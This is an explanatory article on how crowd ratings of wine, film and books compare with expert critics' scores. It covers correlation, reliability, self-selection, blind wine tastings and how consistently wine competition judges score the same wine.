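# Agreement between crowd scores and expert critics in wine, film and books

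## How crowd and critic scores are made and compared

Wines, films and books often have two kinds of published score. A crowd score summarizes ratings by many people who are not professional judges, such as a wine's average rating on the app Vivino, a film's on the database IMDb or a book's on the readers' site Goodreads. A critic score is the rating of one professional reviewer, or a summary of several. Because thousands of items now have both kinds of score, researchers can use statistics to test part of the centuries-old argument about whether the wider public has good taste.

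Agreement between crowds and critics varies with the product and with what is compared. Kopsacheilis, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourcing the assessment of wine quality*, compared Vivino averages for red Bordeaux with professional critics' scores. Vivino's drinkers and Jeff Leve, a critic who specialises in the region, agreed on the best harvest year between 2004 and 2016 (2005) and the worst (2013). Agreement on individual wines was looser. Across 371 wines, the correlation between Vivino and eight critical sources averaged 0.40, on a scale from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The correlation can be much higher for films. Holbrook and Addis (2007), in *Taste versus the Market*, found 0.92 between critics' scores and IMDb averages for 219 films from the year 2000. Critics' scores are harder to collect for books because reviewers seldom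 give novels a number. Reader ratings are plentiful, and Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, counted 967,075 Amazon reviews of 32,878 books, with an average of 4.02 stars out of five.

Experts have training or paid experience in judging the thing they rate, and lay raters have neither. When the two groups disagree, they may simply have different tastes, but other factors also affect ratings. In *Online Reviews*, Bondi and Rossi (2026) break a rating down into the quality the person experienced, the expectations they brought, the context, their private taste, any strategic distortion, and the decision to post a rating at all. Any of these could cause a gap between crowd and critic scores, and the cause matters to anyone deciding whose judgment to follow, such as a shopper choosing a wine or a company training an AI assistant on people's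 approval.

### Enjoyment, judged excellence, popularity and price

Enjoyment is how much a person liked an item, and judged excellence is how good they say it is. The two often differ. For example, a viewer can admire a three-hour film without enjoying it. Popularity is the number of people who bought, watched, read or rated the item, and price is what the seller charges for it.

A star rating can mix enjoyment with judged excellence, and the mix probably depends on the form's wording. When Hu and colleagues collected their data, Amazon's scale ran from "least satisfied" to "most satisfied", which sounds like a question about enjoyment. IMDb's scale ran from "awful" to "excellent", so Holbrook and Addis treat its averages as judged excellence. Voters may not observe this distinction, since someone who loved a film will tend to give it a high number whatever the label says.

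Holbrook and Addis measured a film's popularity by the number of people who voted on it on IMDb, using a logarithmic scale to limit the influence of a few blockbusters. Across 219 films, critics' scores had a correlation of 0.92 with average IMDb ratings but only 0.25 with this vote count. Whether the public appears to share the critics' judgment therefore depends on which measure is used. The vote count is also a debatable measure of popularity. Holbrook and Addis assume that more votes mean more people liked or recommended the film, but a film on many screens also collects votes from people who disliked it, and the vote count had a correlation of 0.60 with an index of opening screens, box-office takings and video rentals.

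Price is an even weaker stand-in, at least for wine. A meta-analysis by Oczkowski and Doucouliagos (2015), cited by Kopsacheilis and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.30 between price and people's reports of quality. A bottle's price reflects the cost of land, scarcity and the estate's fame as well as taste.

Researchers' definitions of quality determine in advance which of these four measures counts as quality and which are proxies for it. Hu and colleagues define quality as consumers' collective assessment of a product's perceived value, so a crowd average is right by definition if the whole crowd takes part. Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of research on online ratings, instead posits a hypothetical objective reviewer. Holbrook and Addis adopt expert judgment as a working standard because society treats it as one, which makes critics' scores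 right by definition.

Some researchers compare both groups' scores with a measure that doesn't depend on either group's opinion. Kopsacheilis and colleagues used the weather, because warm growing seasons and dry Augusts are good for Bordeaux grapes. Vivino users and critics both gave higher scores to wines from warmer growing seasons and lower scores after a wet August. Weather and a time trend together accounted for about 60% of the variation between vintages of the same wine in critics' scores and about 40% in Vivino's. This is decent evidence that both groups respond to the wine itself. The higher figure for critics does not mean they are better judges of wine, since grape health is only one part of what people want from it.

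### Score gap and correlation

Even when crowds and critics rate the same thing, "agreement" can mean two things. It can mean a small score gap (the difference between an item's crowd and critic scores on a common scale) or a high correlation between the two sets of scores. The invented scores below, out of 100, have a large gap but are perfectly correlated.

| Item | Crowd score | Critic score | Score gap (crowd minus critic) |
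|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| E | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The critics mark every item 20 points below the crowd, and the correlation is exactly 1. Anyone who only wants to know which item to pick gets the same answer from either column. Now keep the crowd's scores and change the critics':

| Item | Crowd score | Critic score | Score gap (crowd minus critic) |
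|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 90 | -10 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| E | 50 | 80 | -30 |

Both columns average 70, so the average gap is zero and critics are no harsher than the public overall. Equal averages don't show that the two groups agree on individual items. Here, the crowd's favourite is the critics' second-worst, and the crowd's last choice is the critics' second-best. The correlation between the columns is also zero.

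The arithmetic makes the reason plain. With x for the crowd's scores, y for the critics' and a bar for each group's average, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Each score enters the calculation only as its distance from its own group's average, so a group's general severity does not affect the result. In the second table, the crowd's distances are 20, 10, 0, -10 and -20, and the critics' are -10, 20, 0, -20 and 10. The item-by-item products are -200, 200, 0, 200 and -200, which sum to zero. In the first table, the two sets of distances are identical, so the fraction equals 1.

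Gaps have a further weakness, which is that they need a common scale and there is often no natural one. Take four stars on a scale from one to five. Multiply by 20 and it becomes 80 out of 100. But the lowest possible mark is one star, not zero, so four stars is three-quarters of the way up the scale, which makes it 75. A five-point gap can appear or vanish with that choice alone. Groups also stretch their scales differently: across the Bordeaux vintages, ten extra points from Leve went with only about 0.14 of a star more on Vivino. (Film sites that publish the percentage of favourable reviews raise a worse problem, since that figure is not an average mark on any scale.)

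One common way to compare raters with different marking systems is to convert their marks to standard scores. Before pooling their critics, Kopsacheilis and colleagues subtracted each critic's average from that critic's marks and divided the result by the spread. This method gives every rater an average of zero, so a study based on standard scores cannot show whether critics are harsher than the crowd.

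### Reliability, and how noise lowers a correlation

When the correlation between a critic's scores and a crowd's is 0.54, the disagreement may be mostly noise rather than a difference of taste. People do not give the same item the same score every time, because of mood, fatigue, the wine they drank just before or a slip of the thumb. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that would recur if the same judges scored the items again. It ranges from 0, when the scores are pure chance, to 1, when every difference between items would recur.

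Reliability can be measured by having the same critic taste the same wines again or by having a new critic of the same kind taste them. A critic with a lasting preference for oak will look reliable when tasting the wines again, because the preference affects both sets of scores. If a new critic tastes them instead, that preference counts as noise because it doesn't carry over. Studies differ in which kind of repetition their reliability figures refer to, so the figures are not interchangeable.

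Whichever version applies, noise pulls correlations towards zero in a predictable way. Think of each observed score as a stable part plus a random error. If the crowd's errors have nothing to do with the critics' errors, they contribute nothing, on average, to the way the two sets move together. They do widen the spread of each set, though, and the correlation divides the joint movement by the spread. The result is the attenuation formula:

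observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The "true" correlation is the one between the stable parts of the two sets of scores. Suppose, hypothetically, that a single critic's scores have a reliability of 0.5, a crowd average has a reliability of 0.9, and the true correlation between what the critic values and what the crowd values is 0.8. The observed correlation would then be about 0.54, which is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.9). More than half of the shortfall from 1 would come from unreliability in the scores rather than differences in taste. Even if critic and crowd had identical standards, the expected correlation would be only √0.45, or about 0.67.

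Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The estimate is only as good as those reliabilities, and it assumes that the two sets of errors are independent. That assumption fails if drinkers and critics both see a famous label and mark up the wine for it, because the shared error raises the observed correlation instead of lowering it.

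By the same formula, the correlation of 0.92 that Holbrook and Addis found between critics and IMDb voters implies that the product of the two reliabilities is at least 0.84, if the errors are independent. Both sets of film scores must therefore be quite stable. There is separate evidence of this for IMDb, where average scores from the first couple of years after release had a correlation of 0.95 with averages from the next couple of years.

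### What averaging can and cannot remove

That stability comes from numbers. The films in the sample had on average about 5,800 IMDb ratings each in the first period, and about 79 professional reviews. When many people rate an item independently, some err upwards and some downwards, and much of the error cancels. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n raters from the reliability of one, written here as ρ:

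reliability of the average = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If a single lay rater has a reliability of 0.25, meaning that three-quarters of the variation in their scores is chance, ten such raters together have a reliability of 2.5 / 3.25, or about 0.77. That is higher than the 0.6 of a fairly steady expert. The gains shrink quickly. Going from one rater to two raises reliability from 0.25 to 0.40, about as much as going from ten to fifty, which raises it from 0.77 to 0.94. In Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Jack Soll, who studies decision making, gives a matching rule of thumb that a second person improves the accuracy of a group estimate as much as going from ten people to fifty.

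These two formulas allow a rough check on the Bordeaux result. The correlations that Kopsacheilis and colleagues report between pairs of critics average about 0.57, which can serve as an estimate of one critic's reliability. If Vivino's drinkers were trying to measure exactly what the critics measure, only more noisily, a correlation of 0.40 between Vivino and a critic would imply that the Vivino averages have a reliability of about 0.28. The median wine had 73 Vivino ratings, so by the Spearman-Brown formula a single rating would have a reliability of around 0.005, which would make it almost indistinguishable from a random number. That is hard to believe, so noise alone does not seem to explain why the crowd agrees with critics less than critics agree with one another.

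A likelier reason is that the two groups rated the wines at different ages. The critics tasted barrel samples six to eight months old and tried to predict how the wine would develop. Vivino users drank the wine about seven years after the harvest on average and rated how much they enjoyed it. Kopsacheilis and colleagues found that Vivino ratings of any given vintage rose as the wine aged, as one would expect if drinkers rate a young, astringent Bordeaux on its current taste rather than its potential. The calculation above is loose, however, because the critics tasted at the same kind of trade event, and any errors they shared would raise the 0.57.

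Averaging does not remove errors that raters share, whether the raters are crowds or critics. Steyvers and Miller (2014), in *Cognition and Collective Intelligence*, use the example of guessing how many marbles are in a jar. Independent mistakes tend to cancel in the group's average, but if something about the marbles leads everyone to guess high, the average will be too high, and more guesses will make it more precise without correcting it. In the same way, if every drinker adds half a star because the bottle was expensive, the crowd score will be half a star too high. The score will still be reliable, because reliability measures whether a result would recur, not whether the score measures what its readers think it does.

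Sterner expresses this as a simple model in which each rating is the true value plus an error. As ratings accumulate, their average approaches the true value if the errors average zero, are not too widely scattered, and are unrelated to one another. Fake reviews can keep the errors from averaging zero. Imitation makes the errors related, because people who see a high average before they rate may drift towards it. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of just 0.1, an average over any number of raters is never more precise than an average over ten independent ones.

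### Who rates

Crowd scores are also affected by self-selection. People choose what to consume and whether to rate it, so raters are not a random sample of any wider group. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017) divide self-selection into two stages. The first is acquisition bias, in which people mostly buy what they already expect to like. The second is underreporting bias, in which delighted or furious buyers are more likely to write a review than mildly content ones. Together these produce a J-shaped distribution, with many top marks, some bottom marks and few in between. About 78% of the Amazon book ratings in their 2007 paper were four or five stars. When they had every respondent in an experiment rate one product, however strongly each felt about it, the ratings had a single peak in the middle and a clearly lower average than the same product had on Amazon. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020)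 examined over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and confirmed that people with extreme views are more inclined to post them.

If self-selection raised every item's score by the same amount, it would widen the score gap and leave the correlation unchanged, as in the first table above. Holbrook and Addis cite a validation study that found a correlation of 0.84 between IMDb ratings and those of a nationally representative sample of 1,970 people, which is some evidence that self-selection does not greatly distort films' relative scores. But IMDb's voters could have been more generous throughout without lowering the correlation, and at 0.84 some films may still have gained more than others. *Alone, Together*, a study of Goodreads ratings, gives reason to expect such uneven gains. It argues that self-selection favors weaker and more divisive books, because the people who buy a book despite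 its known faults have a strong taste for that sort of book. An excellent novel that everyone feels obliged to try also attracts readers without such a taste, so its ratings benefit less.

Crowd averages also depend on how experienced the raters are. In *The Good, the Bad and the Picky*, Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025) measured experience by the number of ratings a person had posted on IMDb or on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Experienced users tended to choose better films, judged by Academy Awards and nominations, and they rated more strictly than novices on over 98% of films. Good films therefore get stricter raters, which brings their averages too close to those of mediocre films. Adjusting for this reversed more than 8% of the comparisons between films in the sample and brought the ratings closer to outside measures of quality such as the Academy Awards, which are decided by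 the votes of film professionals. Part of the apparent disagreement between the public and experts, at least for films, therefore comes from averaging strict and lenient raters who watched different films.

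## Blind tastings of cheap and expensive wine

Blind tastings avoid most of the self-selection in online ratings because the organiser chooses the wines, including some the tasters would never have bought. The tasters don't know what the wines are or what they cost, so their ratings can show whether ordinary drinkers prefer expensive wine when they judge only what is in the glass. This is slightly different from testing whether they agree with critics, but researchers can look up a price for almost any bottle.

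*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 tastings that Robin Goldstein, a food and wine critic, organised in the United States between April 2007 and February 2008. The 506 tasters tried 523 wines that cost between $1.65 and $150 a bottle. The tastings were double-blind, so neither the taster nor the person serving knew anything about a wine except its colour. Before any discussion, tasters answered the question "Overall, how do you find the wine?" by ticking "Bad", "Okay", "Good" or "Great", which the researchers coded from 1 to 4. Tasters could not change their answers afterwards. The researchers treated the answers as a measure of enjoyment, although a taster could also have read the question as being about the wine's quality.

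### What the regression says

About 12% of the tasters had some wine training, such as a sommelier course. To see whether they responded to expensive wine differently from everyone else, Goldstein and colleagues fitted this equation:

rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price) − 0.448 × trained + 0.138 × ln(price) × trained

Here "trained" is 1 for a taster with training and 0 for one without, and ln(price) is the natural logarithm of the price in dollars. Because the price is in logarithms, equal percentage changes have the same predicted effect, whether from $5 to $10 or from $50 to $100.

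For untrained tasters the last two terms are zero, so their predicted rating is 2.337 for a $1 bottle (where the logarithm is zero) and falls by 0.048 with each unit of ln(price). For trained tasters, the predicted rating for a $1 bottle is 2.337 − 0.448, or 1.889, and the slope is −0.048 + 0.138, or +0.090. The 0.138 is the interaction term, which measures how much the two groups' slopes differ. The −0.448 is the difference between the groups at $1, which is less than the cheapest wine in the study cost, so it doesn't measure the general severity of trained tasters. At $10 the difference has shrunk to 0.13.

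| Price | Predicted rating, untrained | Predicted rating, trained |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2.26 | 2.03 |
| $10 | 2.23 | 2.10 |
| $25.70 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| $100 | 2.12 | 2.30 |

The two lines cross where 0.138 × ln(price) equals 0.448, at a price of about $25.70. All the predictions are a little above "Okay", regardless of the price or the taster.

A tenfold increase in price raises ln(price) by about 2.30, so the predicted rating falls by 0.11 for untrained tasters and rises by 0.21 for trained ones. Ratings run from 1 to 4, so these changes are equivalent to a drop of about 4 points and a rise of about 7 on a 100-point scale.

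The paper describes one of its coefficients loosely. In a simpler version of the equation, which ignores training, the slope is −0.038, and the paper describes this as a drop of about 0.04 for a "100% increase in ln(price)". Taken literally, that means doubling the logarithm, which squares the price and would turn a $5 wine into a $25 wine. The coefficient is the predicted change for a one-unit increase in ln(price), which multiplies the price by about 2.7. If the price doubles, the predicted drop is only 0.026. The paper's tenfold comparison uses the logarithm correctly, so the slip doesn't affect it.

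### How much weight the result can bear

Price and training together explain about 0.5% of the variation in ratings. Price alone explains about 0.1%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly -0.03. When Goldstein and colleagues gave each taster a separate baseline, because some people rate more generously than others, the equation explained 18%. Knowing who the taster is therefore helps far more in predicting a rating than knowing what the wine cost. The remaining variation must come from differences between wines that price doesn't track, from personal taste and from noise. Untrained people enjoy expensive wine slightly less on average, but this is almost no help in predicting whether a particular person will like a particular bottle.

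The slopes are also uncertain. The paper's p-values imply that the 95% confidence interval for a tenfold price increase runs from about 1 to 7 points lower for untrained tasters, and from about 1 point lower to 15 points higher for trained tasters. The trained tasters' slope is significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.095), so the data are compatible with no relationship between price and their ratings. The evidence that the two groups' slopes differ is stronger (p = 0.015). Goldstein and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about the trained tasters. The abstract of their April 2008 working paper reported indications of a "positive" relationship between price and enjoyment for this group, and the journal version changed the word to "non-negative".

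Even these p-values may be too low. The nearly 6,000 ratings cover only 523 wines, about a dozen ratings per wine, and only about 60 of the tasters had training. If one $40 wine is unusually harsh, a dozen people will mark it down for the same reason, so their marks are not a dozen independent pieces of evidence about expensive wine. The paper's standard errors allow for uneven scatter in the ratings, but it mentions no adjustment for ratings of the same wine being related.

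To check that extreme prices weren't driving the result, Goldstein and colleagues removed the top and bottom tenths of the price distribution. The slopes became steeper, at −0.182 for untrained tasters and +0.239 for trained ones, which supports the result for everyday wine. But the trimmed sample ran only from $6 to $15, so only about a tenth of the original ratings were for wines above $15. The study therefore provides much less evidence about fine wine than its $150 upper limit suggests. The crossing point of $25.70 lies in this sparse region, and it falls to about $12 with the trimmed sample's coefficients.

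The tasters were unpaid volunteers, and the researchers thought highly educated people and people in the food and wine industries were probably over-represented. The study counted anyone with some training as an expert, a much lower standard than being a professional critic, and it did not collect critics' scores for the wines. Someone who had sold wine for years without taking a course would presumably have counted as untrained, which would blur the comparison. Yet the paper concludes that ordinary drinkers should not expect to enjoy a wine more because it is expensive or because experts appreciate it. The data directly support the advice about price, but the advice about experts depends on assuming that slightly trained volunteers have the same preferences as critics.

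The regression also cannot show that training changed anyone's taste. Goldstein and colleagues ask whether the trained tasters acquired their preferences or had an innate ability that led them to take up wine training. Some later evidence bears on this question, though it concerns skill at blind tasting rather than enjoyment. Wang and Prešern (2018), in *Does Blind Tasting Work*, analysed training data from the Oxford University Blind Tasting Society. Capehart (2019), in *Does Blind Tasting Work*, reanalysed their data and found that training had only a small effect on accuracy, even before allowing for the possibility that better tasters train more. He suggests that training may only select people who were already good.

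### Whether people can tell the wines apart

Untrained drinkers might fail to prefer expensive wine because they cannot taste the difference, or because they can taste it but don't like it. Roman Weil, a professor of accounting, ran three experiments in the early 2000s that help to separate these explanations. Wine Gourd's *Can non-experts distinguish anything about wine* (2016) describes them. Weil used a triangle test, in which each taster receives three unlabelled glasses, two of them containing the same wine, and has to pick out the odd one. Someone guessing would be right a third of the time.

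One experiment used two wines from the same producer but different years. Robert Parker, a famous American critic, had rated one vintage between "average" and "appalling" and the other between "excellent" and "the finest". Another experiment compared a producer's regular bottling with its "reserve", a more expensive wine made from selected grapes or barrels. The third used pairs of similar wines that the same critic had described in entirely different words.

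| Difference between the wines | Tasters | Correct answers | Pairs on which tasters beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or poor vintage | 593 | 41% | 1 of 6 |
| Reserve or regular bottling | 855 | 40% | 6 of 13 |
| Critic's description | 321 | 51% | 6 of 10 |

In a passage from the reserve study quoted by Wright (2013) in *The Reserve*, Weil describes the tasters as mainly business students and alumni of the University of Chicago, "experienced and enthusiastic wine drinkers, but not experts", who paid to take part. The only vintage pair they could tell apart was a Bordeaux from Pomerol. This fits the evidence from Vivino, whose users agreed with a specialist critic about the best and worst Bordeaux vintages, and suggests that the year still matters in Bordeaux even if it matters less elsewhere.

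A score of 40% overstates how many people could taste the difference, because it includes lucky guesses. If a share d of tasters can tell the wines apart and everyone else guesses, the proportion of correct answers is d + (1 − d)/3. Setting this equal to 0.40 gives d = 0.10, which suggests that only about one taster in ten could distinguish the reserve from the regular wine. The same calculation gives about 12% for the vintages and about 27% for the experiment with contrasting descriptions.

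The wines on which tasters failed to beat chance may still have been distinguishable. Each vintage pair had between 54 and 119 tasters. With 54, about 46% would have to answer correctly for the result to be clearly better than guessing, so if only one taster in ten could tell the wines apart, the test would usually miss it. The totals across all pairs are therefore more informative than a count of the pairs on which tasters beat chance.

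Weil then looked at which wine people preferred, counting only those who had identified the odd glass. They divided about evenly between the good and the poor vintage, and between the reserve and the regular bottling. He concluded that even people who can detect the difference prefer the expensive wine no more often than chance would predict. The correction for guessing weakens this conclusion, because about three-quarters of those who answered correctly in the reserve experiment would have been guessing, and their preferences would split evenly whatever the wines were like. Even if every taster who could tell the wines apart had preferred the reserve, it would have won only about 62% of the votes. Weil's even split is therefore evidence against a strong and universal preference for the reserve among people who can taste the difference, but a milder preference could easily have gone undetected.

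The preferences did differ from chance for two of the reserve pairs. Tasters strongly preferred a $26 Californian chardonnay to the same producer's $13 version. But they preferred the 1994 Les Forts de Latour, at $56, to the 1994 Château Latour, which at $200 was the most expensive wine in the experiment. The Château Latour may have been too young, since Weil's *Analysis of Reserve and Regular Bottlings* (2005) also found that preference for the reserve increased as it aged. Age was a likely reason for the loose agreement between Vivino users and Bordeaux critics too.

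Goldstein and colleagues cite Weil's experiments in support of their own and state that the wines in both the vintage and the reserve tests differed in price "by an order of magnitude", or about tenfold. This is wrong for at least the reserve wines, whose price ratios ranged from 1.13 to 3.57 according to Wine Gourd. Wine Gourd also points out that Weil asked people which wine they preferred, not which they thought was better. His results therefore cannot distinguish a taster who recognised the reserve as the finer wine but preferred the other from one who had no sense of quality.

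At the Edinburgh International Science Festival in 2011, Richard Wiseman, a psychologist at the University of Hertfordshire, asked volunteers to taste a single wine each and say whether it was cheap (under £5) or expensive (£10 to £30). *Expensive and inexpensive wines taste the same, research shows* (Georgiou, 2011) reports that over 400 members of the public took part and that their accuracy was exactly 50%, the rate expected from guessing. *Buy cheap, enjoy* (Cooper, 2025) gives the number of tasters as 578 and the accuracy as 53% for white wines and 47% for reds. Wiseman concluded that the cheap wines "taste the same as their expensive counterparts", but his experiment does not show that, because classifying a single glass requires knowing what expensive wine usually tastes like. Someone without that knowledge could fail even if the two kinds tasted nothing alike. The result does show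 that most people cannot tell from taste alone whether a wine is cheap or expensive.

### Later tests, and an objection to blind tasting

Goldstein's tastings included few expensive bottles, so the most useful follow-up is one with more expensive wine. In *Wine as an Experience Good*, Ashton tested the 2008 finding with red Bordeaux from 2006 and white Burgundy from 2009, priced from $20 to $119. Members of a wine club rated how much they enjoyed each wine in four blind tastings. Enjoyment was unrelated to price in three of them and fell as price rose in the fourth. Four tastings at one club cannot rule out a small positive effect, but they suggest that the lack of a preference for expensive wine extends beyond bottles under $15. The tasters were also not new to wine, which makes it harder to argue that a little experience is enough to make enjoyment rise with price.

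In a later experiment, Christoph Patrick Werner and colleagues had 140 people taste three wines from different price ranges (summarised in Nestle, 2021, *Study*). When tasters had no price information, they rated the wines as differing in intensity but not in pleasantness. People may notice something about an expensive wine without valuing it, but with only three wines, the result could reflect the particular bottles.

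Experience does not seem to make small differences easy to detect either. In *The impact of wine tasters’ expectations on wine quality ratings and willingness-to-pay* (2023), Masset and Raub served five glasses to hospitality students who had already taken wine courses. Two of the glasses repeated earlier wines, and nobody noticed. But the researchers had not told the students to look for repeats, and had given them Parker-style ratings of the first three wines during the session. The study therefore tested whether students would recognise a repeated wine unprompted, not how small a difference they could taste. The Princeton Wine Group, whose members include well-known economists, has looked for differences more deliberately. According to Axios' *Love is blind, especially when it comes to wine* (2025), the group has tasted more than 1,700 wines since the 1980s and analysed the results of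 each tasting statistically. With one notable exception, it has not established dependable differences.

Jeffrey Postman objected to this whole line of research in *Blind Tasting* (2010), a letter to the *Journal of Wine Economics*. He argues that swirling and spitting a series of anonymous samples has little to do with drinking wine. The palate gets used to tannin, each wine affects the impression of the next, and tasters may be anxious about embarrassing themselves. He also thinks that concentrating on a taste can distort it, and cites an experiment with strawberry jam in which students' ratings agreed well with those of experts until the researchers asked the students to write down their reasons, after which there was little agreement.

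Postman's complaint is partly about noise. Tired palates and order effects would pull any relationship between price and enjoyment towards zero, which could explain why the slopes are so small. They would not readily explain why the slopes for trained and untrained tasters point in opposite directions, unless training also helps people cope with the setting, which is possible. Postman also argues that if knowing a wine is expensive makes it more pleasurable, the extra pleasure is real, and a blind tasting leaves it out. That is a fair reason not to use blind tastings to predict how much people will enjoy a bottle at dinner, but they are still just as useful for finding out whether the wine itself is responsible for the enjoyment.

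### Why price still goes with quality ratings

In a much larger body of research, better wines cost more, which can seem to conflict with the blind tastings. *Wine Prices and Quality Ratings* (Oczkowski and Doucouliagos, 2015) combined the results of more than 180 statistical models of wine prices, developed over 20 years and covering many countries. The average partial correlation between a wine's price and its sensory quality rating was 0.30, the figure mentioned earlier. Oczkowski writes in The Conversation's *What drives our wine choice* that the relationship was positive and statistically significant in about 90% of cases.

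These are hedonic price models, which try to explain a product's price by its characteristics. For wine, the characteristics include the quality rating, the producer's reputation, the grape variety, the region and the vintage. The partial correlation of +0.30 means that, among wines alike in the other characteristics, those with higher ratings tend to cost more. Squaring it gives 0.09, so quality ratings account for about 9% of the variation in price that the other characteristics don't explain, which leaves plenty of room for bottles to be overpriced or underpriced.

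The meta-analysis does not contradict Goldstein's result, mainly because the ratings come from different people. Oczkowski and Doucouliagos say the ratings in this literature come from expert tasters, and they mention those tasters' inconsistency as a reason to expect a weaker correlation. Goldstein's slope was negative for people without training, who liked expensive wine slightly less, but positive for his trained tasters, in line with the meta-analysis.

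The two kinds of study also measure different things. A hedonic model estimates how much more buyers pay for a higher-rated wine. *How much are we willing to pay for quality wine* (Núñez, Martín-Barroso and colleagues, 2024), a more recent meta-analysis, measures this as the percentage change in price associated with a change in rating. Ratings can also influence prices directly. Goldstein and colleagues cite research in which Parker's scores raised the price of Bordeaux. A price that rose for that reason would be correlated with the critic's opinion even if no ordinary drinker could taste what the critic liked.

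It is tempting to combine the two findings and conclude that ordinary drinkers disagree with critics, since critics' ratings rise with price and lay enjoyment does not. The correlations are much too weak for that. If lay ratings have a correlation of −0.03 with price, and critics' ratings have one of 0.30, the correlation between lay and critics' ratings must lie within these limits:

(−0.03 × 0.30) ± √[(1 − 0.03²) × (1 − 0.30²)]

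That works out at anywhere from about −0.96 to +0.94. (The 0.30 is a partial correlation, so these limits are only illustrative, but a somewhat different figure would leave them nearly as wide.) Crowds and critics could agree almost completely about which wines are good and still show these two relationships with price, because most of what makes people like a wine has little to do with what it costs. Measuring how far they agree requires both groups' ratings of the same wines. The Bordeaux comparison has these, although Vivino's users, unlike Goldstein's tasters, could see the label.

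## How consistently wine experts judge

Wine experts don't always agree with one another, or even with their own earlier ratings, which limits how closely their scores can match crowd scores even when both groups have rated the same wines. Luxen (2018), in *Consensus between Ratings of Red Bordeaux Wines by Prominent Critics*, distinguishes self-consistency, the match between a critic's repeated ratings of the same wines, from consensus, the match between the ratings of different critics or competitions.

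Robert Ashton's 2012 review of research on experienced judges found an average correlation of 0.34 between judges, according to a working paper quoted in Portugal Premium's *Is there anything like a Wine Critic Consensus?* (2017). Suppose, for illustration, that the same judges' scores had a correlation of 0.5 with their own scores on a second tasting. About a third of the variation in a judge's scores would then come from standards that judges share, 16% from lasting personal taste, such as a fondness for oak, and the remaining half from noise.

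A crowd average doesn't reflect any one judge's personal taste, so consensus among judges limits how closely it can agree with a single judge. Even if a crowd valued exactly what judges as a group value, and its average had no noise, the attenuation formula would give an expected correlation with a single judge of only √0.34, or about 0.58.

### Three glasses from one bottle

Robert Hodgson, a retired oceanography and statistics professor, owned a small winery in northern California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*, he decided to study wine competitions after his wines won at some and received nothing at others.

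In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) analysed the California State Fair's competition from 2005 to 2008, which had 65 to 70 judges each year. Each panel of four judges tasted a flight (a series of wines served together) of 30 wines blind. The flight included three glasses of the same wine. Because these were poured from one bottle, any change in a judge's score had to come from the judge or from the conditions, such as the wine tasted just before.

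Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group, such as silver. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores that ranged from bronze to gold, and the other 80% varied over a narrower range. The Los Angeles Times (2009) describes the worst swings as wider, from gold to no medal.

Random guessing gives a baseline for these figures. A judge who picked at random from gold, silver, bronze and no medal, with equal chances, would put all three glasses in the same group about 6% of the time, not far below the 10% of judges who did so. But the random judge would also put two of the glasses at least two steps apart, such as bronze and gold, about 66% of the time, and few of the real judges were that erratic. This suggests that most judges were imprecise rather than guessing, though the comparison is rough because medals are not equally common and a judge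 may have faced several sets of triplicates. Medal groups also make small changes look large, since a one-point change in score can move a wine into a different group.

Hodgson found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, perhaps because faults are easier to recognise than excellence. Competitions may therefore be better at rejecting poor wines than at choosing which good wines deserve gold medals.

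In a later paper, Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, proposed a minimum standard for calling someone an expert judge. It uses Cohen's weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Hodgson suggested a threshold of 0.7, which means that a judge's disagreement with their own earlier scores must be no more than 30% of what chance would produce. Fewer than 30% of judges met this threshold in both his own study and a similar one by Gawel and Godden. The share who passed depends on the choice of threshold.

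### Gold medals at 13 competitions

Competitions with inconsistent judges could still give dependable awards, because a panel's average score is steadier than one judge's. If judges' scores correlate with one another at 0.34, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of four judges a reliability of about 0.67. *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) tested whether awards carry over from one competition to another. It used 2003 results for more than 4,000 wines, taken from a compilation by a newsletter for wine enthusiasts.

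Wineries entered 2,440 of these wines in more than three competitions. Of those, 47% won at least one gold medal, and 84% of the gold medallists received no award in at least one other competition.

The 84% is weaker evidence of inconsistent judging than it sounds, because a wine entered in many competitions has many chances to win nothing. Hodgson told the Los Angeles Times that about three-quarters of the gold medallists entered in five competitions had won nothing at one or more of them. If a wine won gold at one competition and had a 29% chance of no award at each of the other four, it would win nothing at one or more of them about 75% of the time (1 − 0.71⁴). Hodgson's figure is therefore compatible with gold medallists winning something at roughly seven in ten of their other competitions.

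The number of gold medals per wine is stronger evidence. A press essay quoted in Kevin Meyer's *Fun With Statistics* puts a wine's chance of gold at any given competition at about 9%. If nothing but chance were involved, wines in five competitions would win gold medals in these proportions:

| Gold medals from five competitions | Share of wines expected by chance |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| One | 31% |
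| Two | 6% |
| Three or more | 0.6% |

According to the essay, Hodgson's counts of gold medals nearly matched what chance would produce. He concluded that winning gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning it at another. Chance alone would give about one wine in 15 two or more gold medals, which would probably impress a shopper who saw them on the label.

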